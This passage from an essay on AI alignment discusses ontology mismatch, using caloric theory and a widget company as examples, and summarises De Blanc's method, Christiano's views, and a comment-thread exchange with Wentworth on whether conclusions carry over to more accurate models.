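Caloric is an example of a concept that disappeared. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. This theory correctly predicts that mixing a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C gives water at about 50 °C. Modern physics makes the same prediction, so we can derive from it what the caloric theory got right about mixing.

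Modern physics has no quantity for the amount of caloric in water. A flame or vigorous stirring can bring water to exactly the same warmer state, but heat flows into the water only from the flame. The question of how much heat the warmed water contains therefore has no answer.

Suppose someone told a machine to keep the caloric in a flask of water constant. The machine could keep the temperature constant, keep the energy constant, or prevent heat from passing through the walls. If the water is left alone, all three are equivalent. If someone stirs the water in an insulated flask, no heat passes through the walls, but the temperature and the energy rise. If ice melts in the flask, the energy rises while the temperature stays the same.

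A probe trained on examples without stirring or melting could look very accurate even though its concept had no counterpart. De Blanc's method might provide a warning, because even the best φ would leave a large mismatch. Nobody has established how large the mismatch must be before people should abandon a concept.

Christiano and colleagues think an AI system's ontology is unlikely to differ from ours through a complete change in the physical picture, like the replacement of caloric. They also imagine a system that predicts how societies behave from principles that don't involve what individuals believe or want. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the model don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

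### Which conclusions carry over to a new theory?

Even if a concept has a good counterpart in the more accurate model, advice that uses the concept may no longer hold. A commenter on *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework* said that people sometimes take "it all adds up to normality" to mean that a new theory leaves practical conclusions mostly unchanged. For example, they might say that people should still worry about death even if physics shows there are many worlds. The commenter asked whether Wentworth's proof supports that interpretation.

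Wentworth distinguished claims about which actions work from claims about what is right. He thought something like his theorem might show that if an action is the best way to achieve a goal according to the old model, and both the action and the goal make sense in the new one, then the action is still best. This would depend on how the model learns what happens when someone intervenes.

The commenter replied that new theories usually change some practical conclusions. For example, relativity affects how engineers design satellites. Wentworth agreed and narrowed his claim. If people have tried two actions and one worked better, the new model must reproduce that result. If the new model implies a different action from the old one, the difference should come from a case that the old model predicted badly. The commenter also suggested using normality to test the theory itself, so that a theory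 that seems to lead to paralysis or fanaticism is probably wrong.

Suppose the widget company has tried both discounts and advertisements, and discounts sold more green widgets. If its better model predicts the opposite, the model has an error that the data could correct. If the company has never tried either, the theorem doesn't guarantee any conclusion about which would work. Even a conclusion that the model currently gets right needs to be checked again after an update, because an implied constraint can fail when the model learns something new.

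Judgements of value don't automatically carry over to the more accurate model. Nobody can calculate whether selling green widgets is worthwhile by averaging over the orders, so no constraint on the data can preserve that judgement. Wentworth said that a proof could support a moral conclusion only with added assumptions about morality, and that he prefers to ask what he wants the world to be like.

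The commenter also asked what counts as data. Some people would insist that their data include the fact that a table is real rather than simulated. Wentworth said he mostly ignores this objection, because he doesn't need to answer it to build an AI system or model an economy. The commenter thought the designers of an AI system do have to make such choices, since different choices can favour different theories. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only once someone has decided which features of the data a model has to match.
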